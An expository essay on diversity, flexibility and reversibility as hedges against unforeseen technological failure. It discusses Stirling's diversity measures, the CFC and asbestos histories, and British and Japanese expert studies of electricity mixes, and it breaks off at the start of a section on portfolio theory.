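# Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility as hedges against ignorance

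## Why hedge against failures nobody has foreseen

Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility are three ways to limit the damage when a technology fails in a way nobody foresaw. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in aerosol cans. Before 1974 no risk assessment of CFCs could have included harm to the ozone layer, because nobody had conceived of it. That year Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out that sunlight splits the gases apart high in the atmosphere and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. A year earlier James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air far out at sea, had called them "no conceivable hazard", according to the climate science history *The Discovery of Global Warming*.

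Scientists already knew that the ozone layer could be damaged. In 1970 and 1971 some people feared that supersonic aircraft such as Concorde would damage it, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. But nobody had yet linked such damage to CFCs, which seemed harmless at ground level, so even a careful review of every known hazard of CFCs would have missed the threat to ozone.

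### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, separates this sort of gap from more familiar ones. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling (2012) classifies decisions by how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities. He calls the situation risk when they know both. One of his examples, from *Keep it complex* (2010), is airline safety statistics.

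Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for estimating the odds. The collapse of Canada's cod fishery seems to be an example. Before the collapse, people had considered whether to act early, but they did not know enough to settle the question. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) includes this case in its closing analysis of a set of histories of hazards that regulators mostly caught late.

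Ambiguity is disagreement about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, one side may use "harm" to mean a threat to health and another to mean corporate control of seed. More data on probabilities would not settle this disagreement, which can continue even after the event has happened.

Ignorance means that nobody has identified some of the possible outcomes, as with ozone loss from CFCs before 1974. Stirling treats these four states as people's judgments about their own knowledge, not as objective facts about a technology. Two experts looking at the same evidence can therefore judge it differently.

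The usual protections are designed for risk. An insurer sets a premium from the frequency and size of past losses. An engineer who expects a load of ten tonnes builds for twenty. Both start with a hazard they can name, and a larger margin only adds protection against that hazard. A very strict limit on the toxicity of CFCs would not have protected the ozone layer, and might have made things worse, because CFCs were safer by ordinary measures than the substances they replaced. The stability that made them safe to handle also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

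Insurers can misprice even a hazard that doctors have already described. According to the European Environment Agency, some American and Canadian insurers were wary of asbestos by 1918 but dropped their caution as the evidence of harm mounted, which cost the industry billions of dollars. Insurers therefore have little chance of correctly pricing a hazard that nobody has described.

Some theorists would still assign probabilities under ignorance because they take the Bayesian view that a probability expresses a degree of belief, which a person can always state. Stirling replies that small and equally reasonable changes in the starting assumptions greatly alter these probabilities, and that they cannot be justified when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

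### Three hedges

Diversity, flexibility and reversibility don't require anyone to predict the failure they guard against. This is because, as Stirling argues in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity* (1998), it is easier to describe the available options than every future in which they might fail. Planners can therefore study the technologies without having to list every threat.

The diversity of a mix of options combines variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the mix is divided among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). Stirling later put the three into a single formula. A diverse mix limits how much fails at once and keeps other options running that can take over.

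Using more than one technology can make a total failure less likely. Suppose a country gets all its electricity from one design of power plant, and the design has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would close every plant of its kind. The country then has a 10% chance of losing all its electricity. If it splits supply equally between two designs, each with an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, because both designs would have to be flawed. But the chance of losing half the supply rises from zero to 18%. The average loss is a tenth of supply in both cases.

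Diversity makes failures smaller and more frequent. Under ignorance nobody knows the odds of a flaw, but this holds whatever they are. Diversifying is worthwhile if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. This is surely true of electricity, because a government can ration the remaining supply if only half is lost.

The chance of losing both designs is 1% only if they have nothing in common. Suppose both use the same valve, and the valve accounts for half of each design's 10% chance of a flaw. The chance of losing both then rises to about 5%. If the valve accounts for all of it, the chance is 10%, the same as with one design, and the second design adds no protection. When several units fail together because of one shared fault, it is called common-cause failure.

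Options can fail from a common cause, so it matters how different they are as well as how many there are. When the harm from asbestos finally pushed manufacturers to replace it, they first switched to other mineral fibres of similar size. These turned out to carry much the same risks, though lower ones, because they shared the property that made asbestos harmful.

A monoculture is the extreme case, in which many users rely on one option or on options that share a critical component. Rules can also form a monoculture. *Uncertainty and the dangers of monocultures in regulation, analysis, and practice* (2016) argues that countries that harmonise their rules gain well-known advantages but also come to think alike, so they may all miss the same problem.

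Flexibility is how quickly and cheaply people can change a technology or policy after they adopt it. It shortens the time a failure goes on doing harm, though it doesn't reduce the initial damage. CFCs give some idea of how long a response can take, even after a precise warning. The United States banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and twenty countries signed a convention to protect the ozone layer only in 1985. In between, a satellite programme recorded a large loss of ozone over the Antarctic, but analysts set the readings aside as suspect.

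In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained why flexibility is so hard to keep, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Much of this change comes from lock-in. The more people choose a technology, the more attractive it becomes, because its makers improve with practice and other people build around it. Eventually switching costs too much, even if a better technology is available.

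Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies that would still be cheap to correct once the harm showed, and he judged this by features such as lead time and unit size. His account seems to have a political gap. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how the people a technology affects would influence decisions about it, and a cheap correction is of little use if nobody who wants it has the power to order it.

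Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision that people have already carried out, wholly or in part. CFCs show how it differs from flexibility. Governments could stop production, but nobody could collect the gas already in the air. Some CFCs last more than a century, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, so past releases continue to threaten ozone for decades after production ends.

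The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013), from a second volume of case histories, sets out the argument for giving up some benefits to keep decisions reversible. If regulators restrict a technology on an early warning and research later clears it, they can lift the restriction, and society has lost some years of benefit. If they wait and research confirms the harm, it may be too late to undo it. Critics answer that this invites false alarms. The Agency points to a review of 88 alleged false alarms, which confirmed only four. The review is a good reply to the critics' own list, but it does not measure how often precaution leads to false alarms in general. The argument also assumes that someone will lift a restriction once it proves needless, and that society lost little during the years it was in place.

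### When the hedges conflict

A planner cannot always have diversity, flexibility and reversibility together. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, counts an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewable energy as more diverse than an equal mix of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas, because the sources differ more from one another. But Collingridge used nuclear power as one of his main cases of inflexible technology, and the European Environment Agency lists persistent radioactive contamination among the harms that may be irreversible. Adding reactors to a fossil-fuel system therefore makes the mix more diverse, but makes part of it much harder to change or undo. The reactors help if the unforeseen failure is in the gas supply, but hurt if it is in the reactors themselves.

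Uniformity can sometimes give more flexibility than diversity. Stirling's 1998 paper lists flexibility among the benefits of standardisation, which makes sense if the same repair then works on every unit.

### What the European Environment Agency concluded in 2001

The European Environment Agency's editorial team turned these ideas into advice in the seventh of its twelve lessons, which is to evaluate alternatives alongside the technology under review and to promote "robust, diverse and adaptable technologies", so that surprises do less damage. The reasoning is similar to that for the two power plant designs. Asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (a family of long-lived industrial chemicals) each nearly monopolised their uses worldwide, so the harm was very widespread by the time people recognised it. In 2013 the Agency added that such monopolies prolonged the harm, because the materials' artificially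 low prices held back substitutes.

Taken together, the Agency's own cases are probably stronger evidence for listening to warnings than for keeping a diverse mix of technologies. The team distinguished institutional ignorance, where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. It found institutional ignorance in most of its cases. For example, the decision to introduce the petrol additive MTBE drew on knowledge of engines and air pollution but made little use of the available information about its persistence and its effect on the taste and smell of water. The remedy for institutional ignorance is better communication. The team recommends diversity and adaptability, along with scientific research, for societal ignorance, of which CFCs before 1974 are one of the clearer examples.

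One of the team's suggestions works even when nobody knows anything about the harm. If a substance lasts for decades and spreads everywhere, any problem it turns out to cause will be just as lasting and widespread, so persistence is a warning sign in its own right. Molina and Rowland put the lifetime of CFCs in the atmosphere at 40 to 150 years. Their stability was already known, but people had counted it in the gases' favour, and Lovelock had chosen to track them because they were stable markers of industry. The European Environment Agency notes that Sweden's chemicals policy uses persistence and build-up in living things as stand-ins for effects not yet identified. A test like this would have flagged CFCs, but it would also flag long-lasting substances that are harmless, including some useful ones.

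### What the hedges cost

A country that spreads its orders over several designs builds fewer of each, so it loses economies of scale and the benefits of standardisation, such as experience that carries over from one plant to the next. It also has to keep weaker options that a planner choosing on expected performance alone would have dropped. The diversity premium is the performance or money that people give up for a more diverse mix. Flexibility has a similar cost, since small units that are easy to change usually lack the savings of large ones. Collingridge answered that large, inflexible technologies have a cost of their own, which appears only if the decision proves to be a mistake.

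The argument for diversity can be abused. Almost nobody opposes diversity, so supporters of a failing technology can appeal to it when they have no better argument. Stirling gives the example of the British nuclear industry during electricity privatisation in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He also observes that diversity is less valuable when people are more confident in their assessments of each option. Someone who was sure that those assessments had missed nothing would have little reason to pay extra for diversity.

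## British electricity and the measurement of diversity

In the early 1990s, diversity was the main argument for continued government intervention in Britain's newly privatised electricity industry. Supporters of nuclear power relied on it heavily. But as Stirling complained in *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (1994), nobody had given the idea a formal basis. Because it was unclear what the country should diversify, or how much performance it should give up to do so, the argument could be used to support almost any favoured technology.

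In October 1988 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned electricity generator, gave evidence to the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. The Board tried to put a figure on one benefit of diversity, which was protection against volatile fossil fuel prices. Stirling cites this evidence for the term "diversity premium". Volatile prices are a known hazard with a long record, so the calculation dealt with risk rather than ignorance. It also left out any surprise that might affect the reactors themselves.

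Official definitions were just as loose. In 1998 the Department of Trade and Industry described diversity as "avoiding excessive reliance on any single technology, fuel or other factor", a phrase that Grubb, Butler and Sinden quote in *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation*. This definition does not specify how much reliance is excessive.

### Measuring the mix instead of the threats

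In 1994 Stirling proposed measuring the diversity of the electricity mix instead of trying to predict threats to it. Britain's record gives this approach some support. Much of the debate about energy security concerned dependence on imported fuel, but according to Grubb and colleagues the major interruptions of the previous three decades came from miners' strikes, domestic fuel blockades and occasional power cuts. These events suggest that planners who prepare only for the threat under discussion may prepare for the wrong one, although all of them were foreseeable and so are not examples of ignorance.

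To measure the mix, Stirling borrowed the Shannon index from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of electricity that comes from source i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index reflects how hard it would be to guess which source generated a randomly chosen unit of electricity. With one source there is nothing to guess, so the score is zero. Two equal sources score 0.69, three score 1.10 and ten score 2.30. An uneven mix scores less than an even mix of the same number of sources. If one source supplies 90% and two others supply 5% each, the score is 0.39, well below the score for even two equal sources.

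Grubb and colleagues took a score below 1 on the index to mean that a system depends on one or two sources, and a score above 2 to mean that it is fairly secure against the loss of any one. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, van Dam (2019) converts the index into an effective number of options, which is the number of options with equal shares that would give the same score. The 90% mix contains three sources but has an effective number of about 1.5.

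Just before the government began a review of nuclear power, Stirling used the index to estimate how much the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity. The consultancy NERA used the index in 1994, and the Department of Trade and Industry used it in 1995. Rachel Western's twelve-page reply to Stirling, *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (Western 1995), appeared in the same journal, *Energy Policy*, in January 1995.

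Stirling preferred Shannon to its main rival, the Simpson index, which adds up the squares of the shares. One reason Stirling gave in a 1998 paper was that changing the base of the logarithm never alters how Shannon ranks different mixes, whereas changing Simpson's exponent from 2 to, say, 3 or 12 can. This comparison is unfair because a new logarithm base only multiplies every score by the same number, while a new exponent creates a different index. The ecologist M. O. Hill had already shown in 1973 that Shannon and Simpson belong to one family and differ in how much weight they give to small contributors, so choosing between them is partly a judgement about how much small contributors matter.

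A more serious problem is that the Shannon score depends on how the analyst groups the energy sources. Suppose a country gets a third of its electricity from coal, a third from nuclear power and a third from renewables. The score is 1.10. If the analyst instead counts the renewables as six equal sources (wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas), the score rises to 1.70, even though the power stations are the same.

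The index contains no information about how different the sources are, so anyone could raise the apparent diversity of a favoured technology by subdividing it. This left room for the special pleading that Stirling wanted to end. Grubb and colleagues tried to limit this by counting sources as separate only if there was little correlation in how their fuel was obtained, transported, stored and burned. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't allow for degrees of similarity.

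### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling looked at how ecologists, economists, archaeologists and others measured diversity, and found that they all used some combination of variety, balance and disparity. Variety is measured as a whole number, balance as a set of shares that add up to one, and disparity as a table of distances between each pair of kinds. If two of these stay the same and the third increases, the mix becomes more diverse. Stirling argues that diversity requires all three.

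Variety alone is an inadequate measure of diversity because it ignores how much there is of each kind. A market split evenly among four technologies has the same variety as one where a single technology holds 99% and three others share the rest. Variety also ignores how much the kinds differ, so twenty species of beetle would count as more diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

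Similarly, balance does not measure how much the sources differ from one another. Suppose three sources have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. They could be deep-mined hard coal, open-cast hard coal and brown coal, or wind, hard coal and nuclear power. Both systems have the same variety, balance and Shannon score (0.80), but a shock to the coal industry could stop all of the first and only part of the second.

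A measure based on disparity alone reflects which kinds are present but not how much of each there is. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed such a measure for conservation, but Stirling objected that it would not distinguish a single survivor of a rare species from a healthy breeding population. By such a measure, one wind turbine would add as much diversity to a coal-fired system as a thousand would.

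These properties are also hard to keep apart. Counting the kinds in a mix requires first deciding how different two things must be to be separate kinds. Every count of fuels therefore depends on a judgement about disparity, which usually goes undiscussed.

### The measure D

In 2007 Stirling combined variety, balance and disparity in one formula:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Options i and j have shares pᵢ and pⱼ, dᵢⱼ is the disparity between the two options, and the sum includes each pair once. To find the disparities, an analyst scores every option on a list of attributes and weights the attributes by importance. Each option is then a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute, and the disparity between two options is the straight-line distance between their points.

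Suppose a planner judges the disparity between coal and gas to be 0.3, between coal and wind 0.9, and between gas and wind 0.8. For a mix of half coal and half gas, D is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. The table compares this with other mixes.

| Mix | Shannon index | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half coal, half gas | 0.69 | 0.075 |
| Half gas, half wind | 0.69 | 0.200 |
| Half coal, half wind | 0.69 | 0.225 |
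| A third of each | 1.10 | 0.222 |

The Shannon index gives all the two-way mixes the same score, while D distinguishes the mix of coal and gas from the mixes that include wind. D also deals with the grouping problem. If the planner divides gas into two identical kinds, with a disparity of zero between them, half coal and half gas still scores 0.075 on D, but its Shannon score rises from 0.69 to 1.04.

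Stirling then added two exponents, so that people could give more or less weight to each property:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α × (pᵢ × pⱼ)^β

Setting each exponent to 0 or 1 gives four special cases. The last two columns apply them to the example.

| α | β | Property | A third of each | Half coal, half wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety: the number of pairs | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Balance: pairs weighted by their shares | 0.333 | 0.250 |
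| 1 | 0 | Disparity: the sum of the distances | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | Diversity: the measure D | 0.222 | 0.225 |

He designed the formula to meet ten criteria. The score should be zero if there is only one option or if all the options are effectively identical. It should rise with variety when the options are equally common and equally different, with balance when variety and disparity stay the same, and with disparity when variety and balance stay the same. The formula should accommodate any view of which differences matter, and the score should not change when someone divides the same options into categories differently. The formula should also be as simple as possible, allow explicit weights on variety, balance and disparity, and combine easily with other considerations such as cost.

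The statistician C. R. Rao had published the basic formula in 1982, and Stirling acknowledged in a note that he learned of this only after a journal had accepted his paper. Rao's version counts each pair twice, so its values are double those of D. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes Rao's version as the expected dissimilarity between two individuals drawn at random from a community. Researchers who study citations now usually call the measure Rao-Stirling diversity. Because Rao had published first, ecologists had a literature on the formula's odd properties, including one that contradicts a claim Stirling made for D.

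### Why an even mix can score lower

In the example, an even split among coal, gas and wind has more variety, balance and disparity than half coal and half wind, by Stirling's own special cases. Yet the even split's D is slightly lower, because two thirds of its electricity comes from coal and gas, which are similar. Adding gas reduces the shares of coal and wind, the most different pair.

This comparison doesn't strictly break the balance criterion, because the number of sources changes, but comparing the even three-way mix with one of 48% coal, 4% gas and 48% wind does. The sources and their disparities are the same in both, and the shares are much less even in the second, so its D should be lower. Instead, D rises from 0.222 to 0.228. The highest possible score, 0.235, comes from roughly 35% coal, 20% gas and 45% wind.

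Stirling wrote in 2007 that it was easy to show that D met the balance criterion. He had made the same claim in a 1998 paper, relying on an unpublished working paper. The information scientist Ronald Rousseau later produced a counter-example, which Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) discuss in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*.

The claim does hold when all the options are equally different from one another. An even split then gives the highest score, as *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) notes. When disparities are unequal, the most diverse mix may leave out some options. In the paper's four-species example, the highest score comes from equal numbers of two species and none of the others. In the electricity example, gas would drop out of the most diverse mix if its disparity from wind were 0.6 instead of 0.8.

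Removing an option can sometimes increase diversity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a forest with one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh pine species arrives and becomes as common as the rest, pines dominate the forest even more. Removing that species should therefore make the forest more diverse.

No measure could meet all of Stirling's criteria. Suppose the planner divides gas into two identical kinds, A and B. An even split among coal, gas A and gas B is one third coal and two thirds gas. Regrouping should not affect the score, so this mix should score below an even split between coal and gas, which is more balanced. But the balance criterion also requires the even three-way split to score highest. The regrouping and balance criteria therefore conflict, and a measure used for hedging should drop the balance criterion, because relabelling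 a fuel gives no protection.

An analyst who still wants the even mix to rank higher can lower α. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, a mix with a third of each source scores 0.266, and a mix of half coal and half wind scores 0.237. The exponents are meant to be adjusted this way, but Stirling's framework doesn't specify a correct value. The ranking of two mixes can therefore depend on a choice of exponents that has nothing to do with electricity.

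### Attempts to repair the measure

Under one approach, an even split is not always best. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of measures that use the similarity between each pair of options and express diversity as an effective number of completely different options. Rare options count as much as common ones when a setting called q is 0, and count for less as q rises.

When q is 2 and similarity is one minus disparity, the result is 1 / (1 − 2D). A mix of half coal and half gas is then equivalent to 1.18 completely different sources, and a mix of half coal and half wind to 1.82. These figures are easier to understand than the D values of 0.075 and 0.225, though they rank the mixes in the same order.

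The choice of q can change the ranking. The even three-way mix scores 1.85 at q = 0 and 1.80 at q = 2, while half coal and half wind scores 1.82 at both. But Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, proved that there is always a mix that scores highest at every value of q. In this example it is roughly 35% coal, 20% gas and 45% wind. Planners who agree on the disparities can therefore agree on the most diverse mix even if they disagree about how much small contributors should count.

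Loet Leydesdorff took the opposite approach and tried to keep balance as a separate component. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (2018), he objected that the Rao-Stirling formula uses only two factors, shares and distances, to represent three properties. His index multiplies the fraction of available categories in use, a measure of balance based on the Gini coefficient of inequality, and the average disparity. He tested it on the patents of twenty cities. Boston and Rotterdam tied at 0.80 on Rao-Stirling diversity, but Boston scored 0.49 on the new index and Rotterdam 0.15.

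This is weak evidence for the new index. A higher Gini coefficient means a less equal distribution, so imbalance raised the score in the first version. Leydesdorff and colleagues corrected this later in 2018 by using one minus the Gini coefficient. The corrected index gives equal thirds of coal, gas and wind a score of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for half coal and half wind. But it also has the grouping problem, because dividing gas into two identical kinds cuts the score of half coal and half gas from 0.20 to 0.125.

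### Who decides what counts as different

Disparity is a matter of judgement, so using D may only move special pleading from how fuels are grouped to how different they are said to be. Stirling's 2007 paper includes illustrative data for British electricity, with twenty attributes for each option. The largest weight, 48, goes to whether a source is centralised. Burning fossil fuel gets 24, and reliance on nuclear engineering gets 12. Large coal plants and reactors are both centralised, so these weights make them relatively similar to each other and very different from rooftop solar panels. Someone who gave more weight to fuel would conclude that reactors add much more diversity to a coal-based system.

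Stirling presents D as a way to explore what follows from different points of view, and doesn't claim that any set of weights is objectively right. People can enter their own distances and compare the results, as British and Japanese electricity experts later did. This seems a fair reply. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but writing them down gives opponents something more definite to dispute than a bare statement that reactors add diversity. They can ask, for example, why centralisation should count for four times as much as nuclear engineering.

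### Whether known differences predict unknown failures

Even if everyone agreed on the disparities, D would be useful for hedging only if options that look different also fail in different circumstances. The link is exact in the special case where the disparity between two options is the chance that a surprise stops one but not the other. D then equals the average of L minus the average of L², where L is the share of supply lost.

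To see why, let Xᵢ be 1 if option i fails and 0 if it survives, so that L = Σ pᵢXᵢ. The sum of pᵢpⱼ(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs is Σ pᵢXᵢ² − L², which equals L − L² because Xᵢ² = Xᵢ. The term (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² is 1 when exactly one of the two options fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is their disparity, and the average of the whole sum is D.

If all the options are equally likely to fail, every mix has the same average loss, and the mix with the highest D has the lowest average squared loss. Squaring gives one large loss more weight than several small ones with the same total, which is reasonable when the aim is to hedge.

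In the earlier example of two power plant designs with independent 10% risks, the chance that exactly one fails is 18%, so D for an equal split is 0.18 × 0.25, or 0.045. The average squared loss is 0.055, compared with 0.1 for a single design.

Under ignorance, nobody knows the chances that two power sources will fail together, so the analyst has to use known attributes as a substitute. Sometimes this works well. Grubb and colleagues compared wind speeds for 1,770 pairs of British recording sites over 15 to 20 years and found that the further apart two sites were, the less their winds rose and fell together. Distance is therefore a useful guide to whether calm weather will affect two wind farms at once. But calm weather is a familiar hazard, and distance gives no protection against an unexpected one, such as a flaw in a gearbox that both farms use.

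Manufacturers made this kind of mistake when they replaced asbestos with other fibres of similar size. Such an error can reverse a ranking. If coal and wind plants shared a hidden weakness that made their true disparity 0.2 rather than 0.9, a mix of half coal and half wind would score 0.05, lower than a mix of half coal and half gas.

The best argument for using known attributes anyway is that a surprise needs some way to affect two technologies at once, such as a shared fuel, supplier, component or regulator. Technologies with little in common should therefore have fewer ways to fail together. This is probably true as a tendency, but a distance based on twenty attributes may hardly change when two options share a single part, even if both depend on it completely.

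D can also fail to reflect the risk of total failure even when every disparity is correct, because it compares options only in pairs. Van Dam gives an example with three industries that each employ three occupations. The same reasoning applies to three power plant designs that each need three critical parts. Suppose all three designs share one part in the first arrangement, while each pair shares a different part in the second. Any two designs are equally similar in both arrangements, so D is about 0.27 in each. But one faulty part can close every plant in the first arrangement, and only plants of two designs at most in the second.

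Van Dam's own measure, which takes account of overlap across the whole set, distinguishes the two arrangements, giving 2.08 when all the designs share one part and 1.89 when each pair shares a different one. The first scores higher because it has seven distinct parts in total and the second has six. This may make sense for comparing industries, but it ranks the arrangements in the wrong order for a planner who wants to avoid a blackout. That planner would learn more from a list of the parts each design depends on.

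## British and Japanese experts choose an electricity mix

The most diverse electricity mix may be expensive or dirty, so a planner has to decide how much to sacrifice other goals for diversity. Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki (2009) tested a way of making that decision in interviews with nine energy experts in Britain and Japan in November and December 2007. They combined the measure D with multicriteria mapping, in which people score the options on whatever they think matters. In *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan*, they describe this as the first empirical application of the approach.

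### Scoring the options

Multicriteria mapping starts with a list of options. In the paper's example, the researchers listed nuclear power, coal and wind, and a specialist added gas because Britain relied on it so much.

She then chose worker safety, public health, climate change and the cost of electricity as her criteria. She also ruled out, on principle, any option that risked a single accident costing more than £15 billion or killing more than 10,000 members of the public. This excluded nuclear power, regardless of its other scores.

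Next she gave each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion, with higher scores for better performance. A wide range means she was unsure or the score depended on circumstances. For example, she gave nuclear power 3 to 8 on public health.

Finally, she weighted the criteria. A weight reflects how much the gap between the options' best and worst scores on a criterion matters, not how much the criterion matters in general. Someone who cares more about safety than cost may still give cost the larger weight if the options differ greatly in cost and hardly at all in safety. She gave 10 points to worker safety, 12 to climate change, 20 to public health and 40 to cost.

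To combine the scores, the software rescales each criterion so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then takes a weighted average. With its most optimistic scores, gas gets (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.83 + 12 × 0.44 + 40 × 1) / 82, or 0.88. The last column of the table gives the results for the other options, calculated the same way.

| Option | Worker safety (10) | Public health (20) | Climate change (12) | Cost (40) | Overall |
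|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 5–6 | 7–8 | 3–5 | 7–8 | 0.58–0.88 |
| Wind | 5–6 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 5–7 | 0.39–0.84 |
| Coal | 4–5 | 4–5 | 1–3 | 6–7 | 0.20–0.50 |
| Nuclear (ruled out) | 5–6 | 3–8 | 9–10 | 5–6 | 0.19–0.63 |

Gas ranks first and wind second, but their ranges overlap so much that wind could easily be the better choice. The specialist had not expected so much overlap. If she had relaxed her accident limit, nuclear power would have ranked third, ahead of coal.

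### Working out disparity from the same scores

The researchers also used these scores to estimate how different the options were. They divided each option's rescaled scores by their total, which removes the option's overall quality and leaves a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. At the midpoints of the specialist's ranges, with equal weights, coal gets 45% of its total from cost and 10% from climate change, while wind gets 11% from cost and 32% from climate change. The disparity between two options is the squared distance between their profiles, which is 0.17 for coal and wind and 0.03 for coal and gas.

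These figures seem reasonable, but the disparity between nuclear power and wind is also only about 0.03. They come out almost as similar as coal and gas because both emit little carbon and the specialist thought they cost about the same. Yet they share no fuel and very few parts, and a hidden flaw in a reactor would not stop a wind turbine. A hedge needs technologies that won't fail together, and disparity based on performance is a poor guide to which those are.

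Experts could correct this by adding other attributes, such as the type of fuel, but few did. Many found it hard to judge how different two options were separately from how well they performed. Yoshizawa and colleagues write that extra attributes usually make little difference, but the pilot is weak evidence for that because so few experts added any.

### How much performance to give up

The value of a mix is its performance plus delta times its diversity:

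V = Σ pᵢ sᵢ + δ Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ ιᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the overall score of option i, pᵢ is its share of the mix and dᵢⱼ is the disparity between options i and j. Delta (δ) is how much performance someone would give up for one more unit of diversity. The interaction term ιᵢⱼ is normally 1, but an expert can raise it slightly for two options that work well together, or lower it for two that interfere with each other.

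Suppose there are only two options, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and a disparity of 1. If the stronger option has a share p, the value of the mix is p + 0.8(1 − p) + δp(1 − p). This value is highest when p = 0.5 + 0.1/δ, or when p = 1 if the formula gives a share above 1.

| δ | Share of the stronger option | Performance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
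| 0.5 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.24 |

The planner chooses only the stronger option until δ exceeds 0.2, because that is the gap in performance between the two options. At a δ of 0.5, the diversity premium is 0.06. The stronger option's share never falls below half, however high δ goes, so the premium never exceeds 0.10. If interference between the options lowered the interaction term to 0.8, the stronger option's share at a δ of 0.5 would rise from 70% to 75%.

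The method does not determine the right value of δ. It has to be a judgement, because under ignorance there is no record of past surprises from which to estimate it. The software therefore draws the best mix for each value of δ across a wide range, so experts can see how much performance they would give up for more diversity.

### What the experts chose

The four British and five Japanese experts included academics, heads of research institutes, industry executives and a government councillor. Each interview took one to three hours. The researchers supplied a core list of options and some background data, which the experts could change.

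When only performance counted, the experts chose very different mixes. An executive at a large British utility chose 95% nuclear power and 5% fuel cells. The head of a private Japanese institute relied mainly on solar panels. A British economist's mix was mostly gas and coal with carbon capture, because wind and hydropower scored best but could supply only a limited amount. As δ rose, the utility executive's nuclear share fell steeply and many other sources entered the mix. The Japanese councillor's mix hardly changed, because the maximum shares he or she had set for each source added up to only about 100%, which left the software little room to vary the mix.

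British experts tended to favour gas turbines and wind, while Japanese experts favoured coal, nuclear power and hydropower. The countries' different resources may explain much of this difference. Some of it may come from how the options were labelled, since the comparison listed gas turbines and liquefied natural gas (LNG) separately, and Japan imports its gas as LNG. The Japanese experts also finished faster and used 5 to 10 criteria each, compared with 7 to 14 for the British. The interviewers thought the Japanese experts were less comfortable with such a subjective exercise.

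The two groups agreed more about how the options differed. Most experts' scores separated renewables from conventional plants, although three Japanese experts' scores grouped hydropower with conventional plants. In all nine cases, the renewables differed from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas did. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that official statistics understate the diversity of renewables by putting them in a single category. Their conclusion is a useful answer to the Shannon index's grouping problem, but it depends on the same performance-based disparities that make wind and nuclear power look alike.

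LNG dropped out of two Japanese experts' mixes as δ rose, which puzzled them because both thought it quite different from oil. Its profile lay between those of other fuels, and the mix with the highest D can leave such an option out. The researchers' remedy was to add attributes that set LNG apart. This is reasonable if the expert can name a real difference, but someone who keeps adding attributes until the answer looks right is only recovering their original intuition.

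The researchers also tested how changing the inputs affected each mix. They concluded that mixes typically differed more between experts than they did for any one expert, even when an input was changed by a factor of ten. They gave no numerical measure of either difference, and their detailed example covers only the British economist. In that example, dividing the weight on cost by about three made coal with carbon capture the leading source when performance mattered most, while multiplying it by three made gas the leading source. The finding is plausible, but the example shows that one expert's leading source could depend on a single weight.

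The nine interviews show that the method is workable and that knowledgeable experts can disagree about the best mix, which is a problem for any study that presents a single optimal mix as the expert answer. The sample is too small to show that British and Japanese experts differ in general, especially as the researchers chose participants for their variety. A larger sample would help, but it would still record only what experts already know about each technology.

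The experts' mixes also became more alike in their share of renewables as δ rose. The researchers saw this as some support for the idea that diversity helps people with opposing views to agree. The convergence may be largely arithmetic, since a high δ pushes everyone towards a spread of sources. Also, no expert had to accept anyone else's mix.

### Portfolios based on past prices

Another way to choose a mix is to treat power plants as an investor treats shares. *Portfolio-Based Electricity Generation Planning* (Awerbuch, 2006) uses mean–variance portfolio theory to find mixes with the lowest risk for a given expected cost. Risk is how much the cost of the whole mix varies, which depends on how much each source's cost varies and whether the costs rise and fall together.

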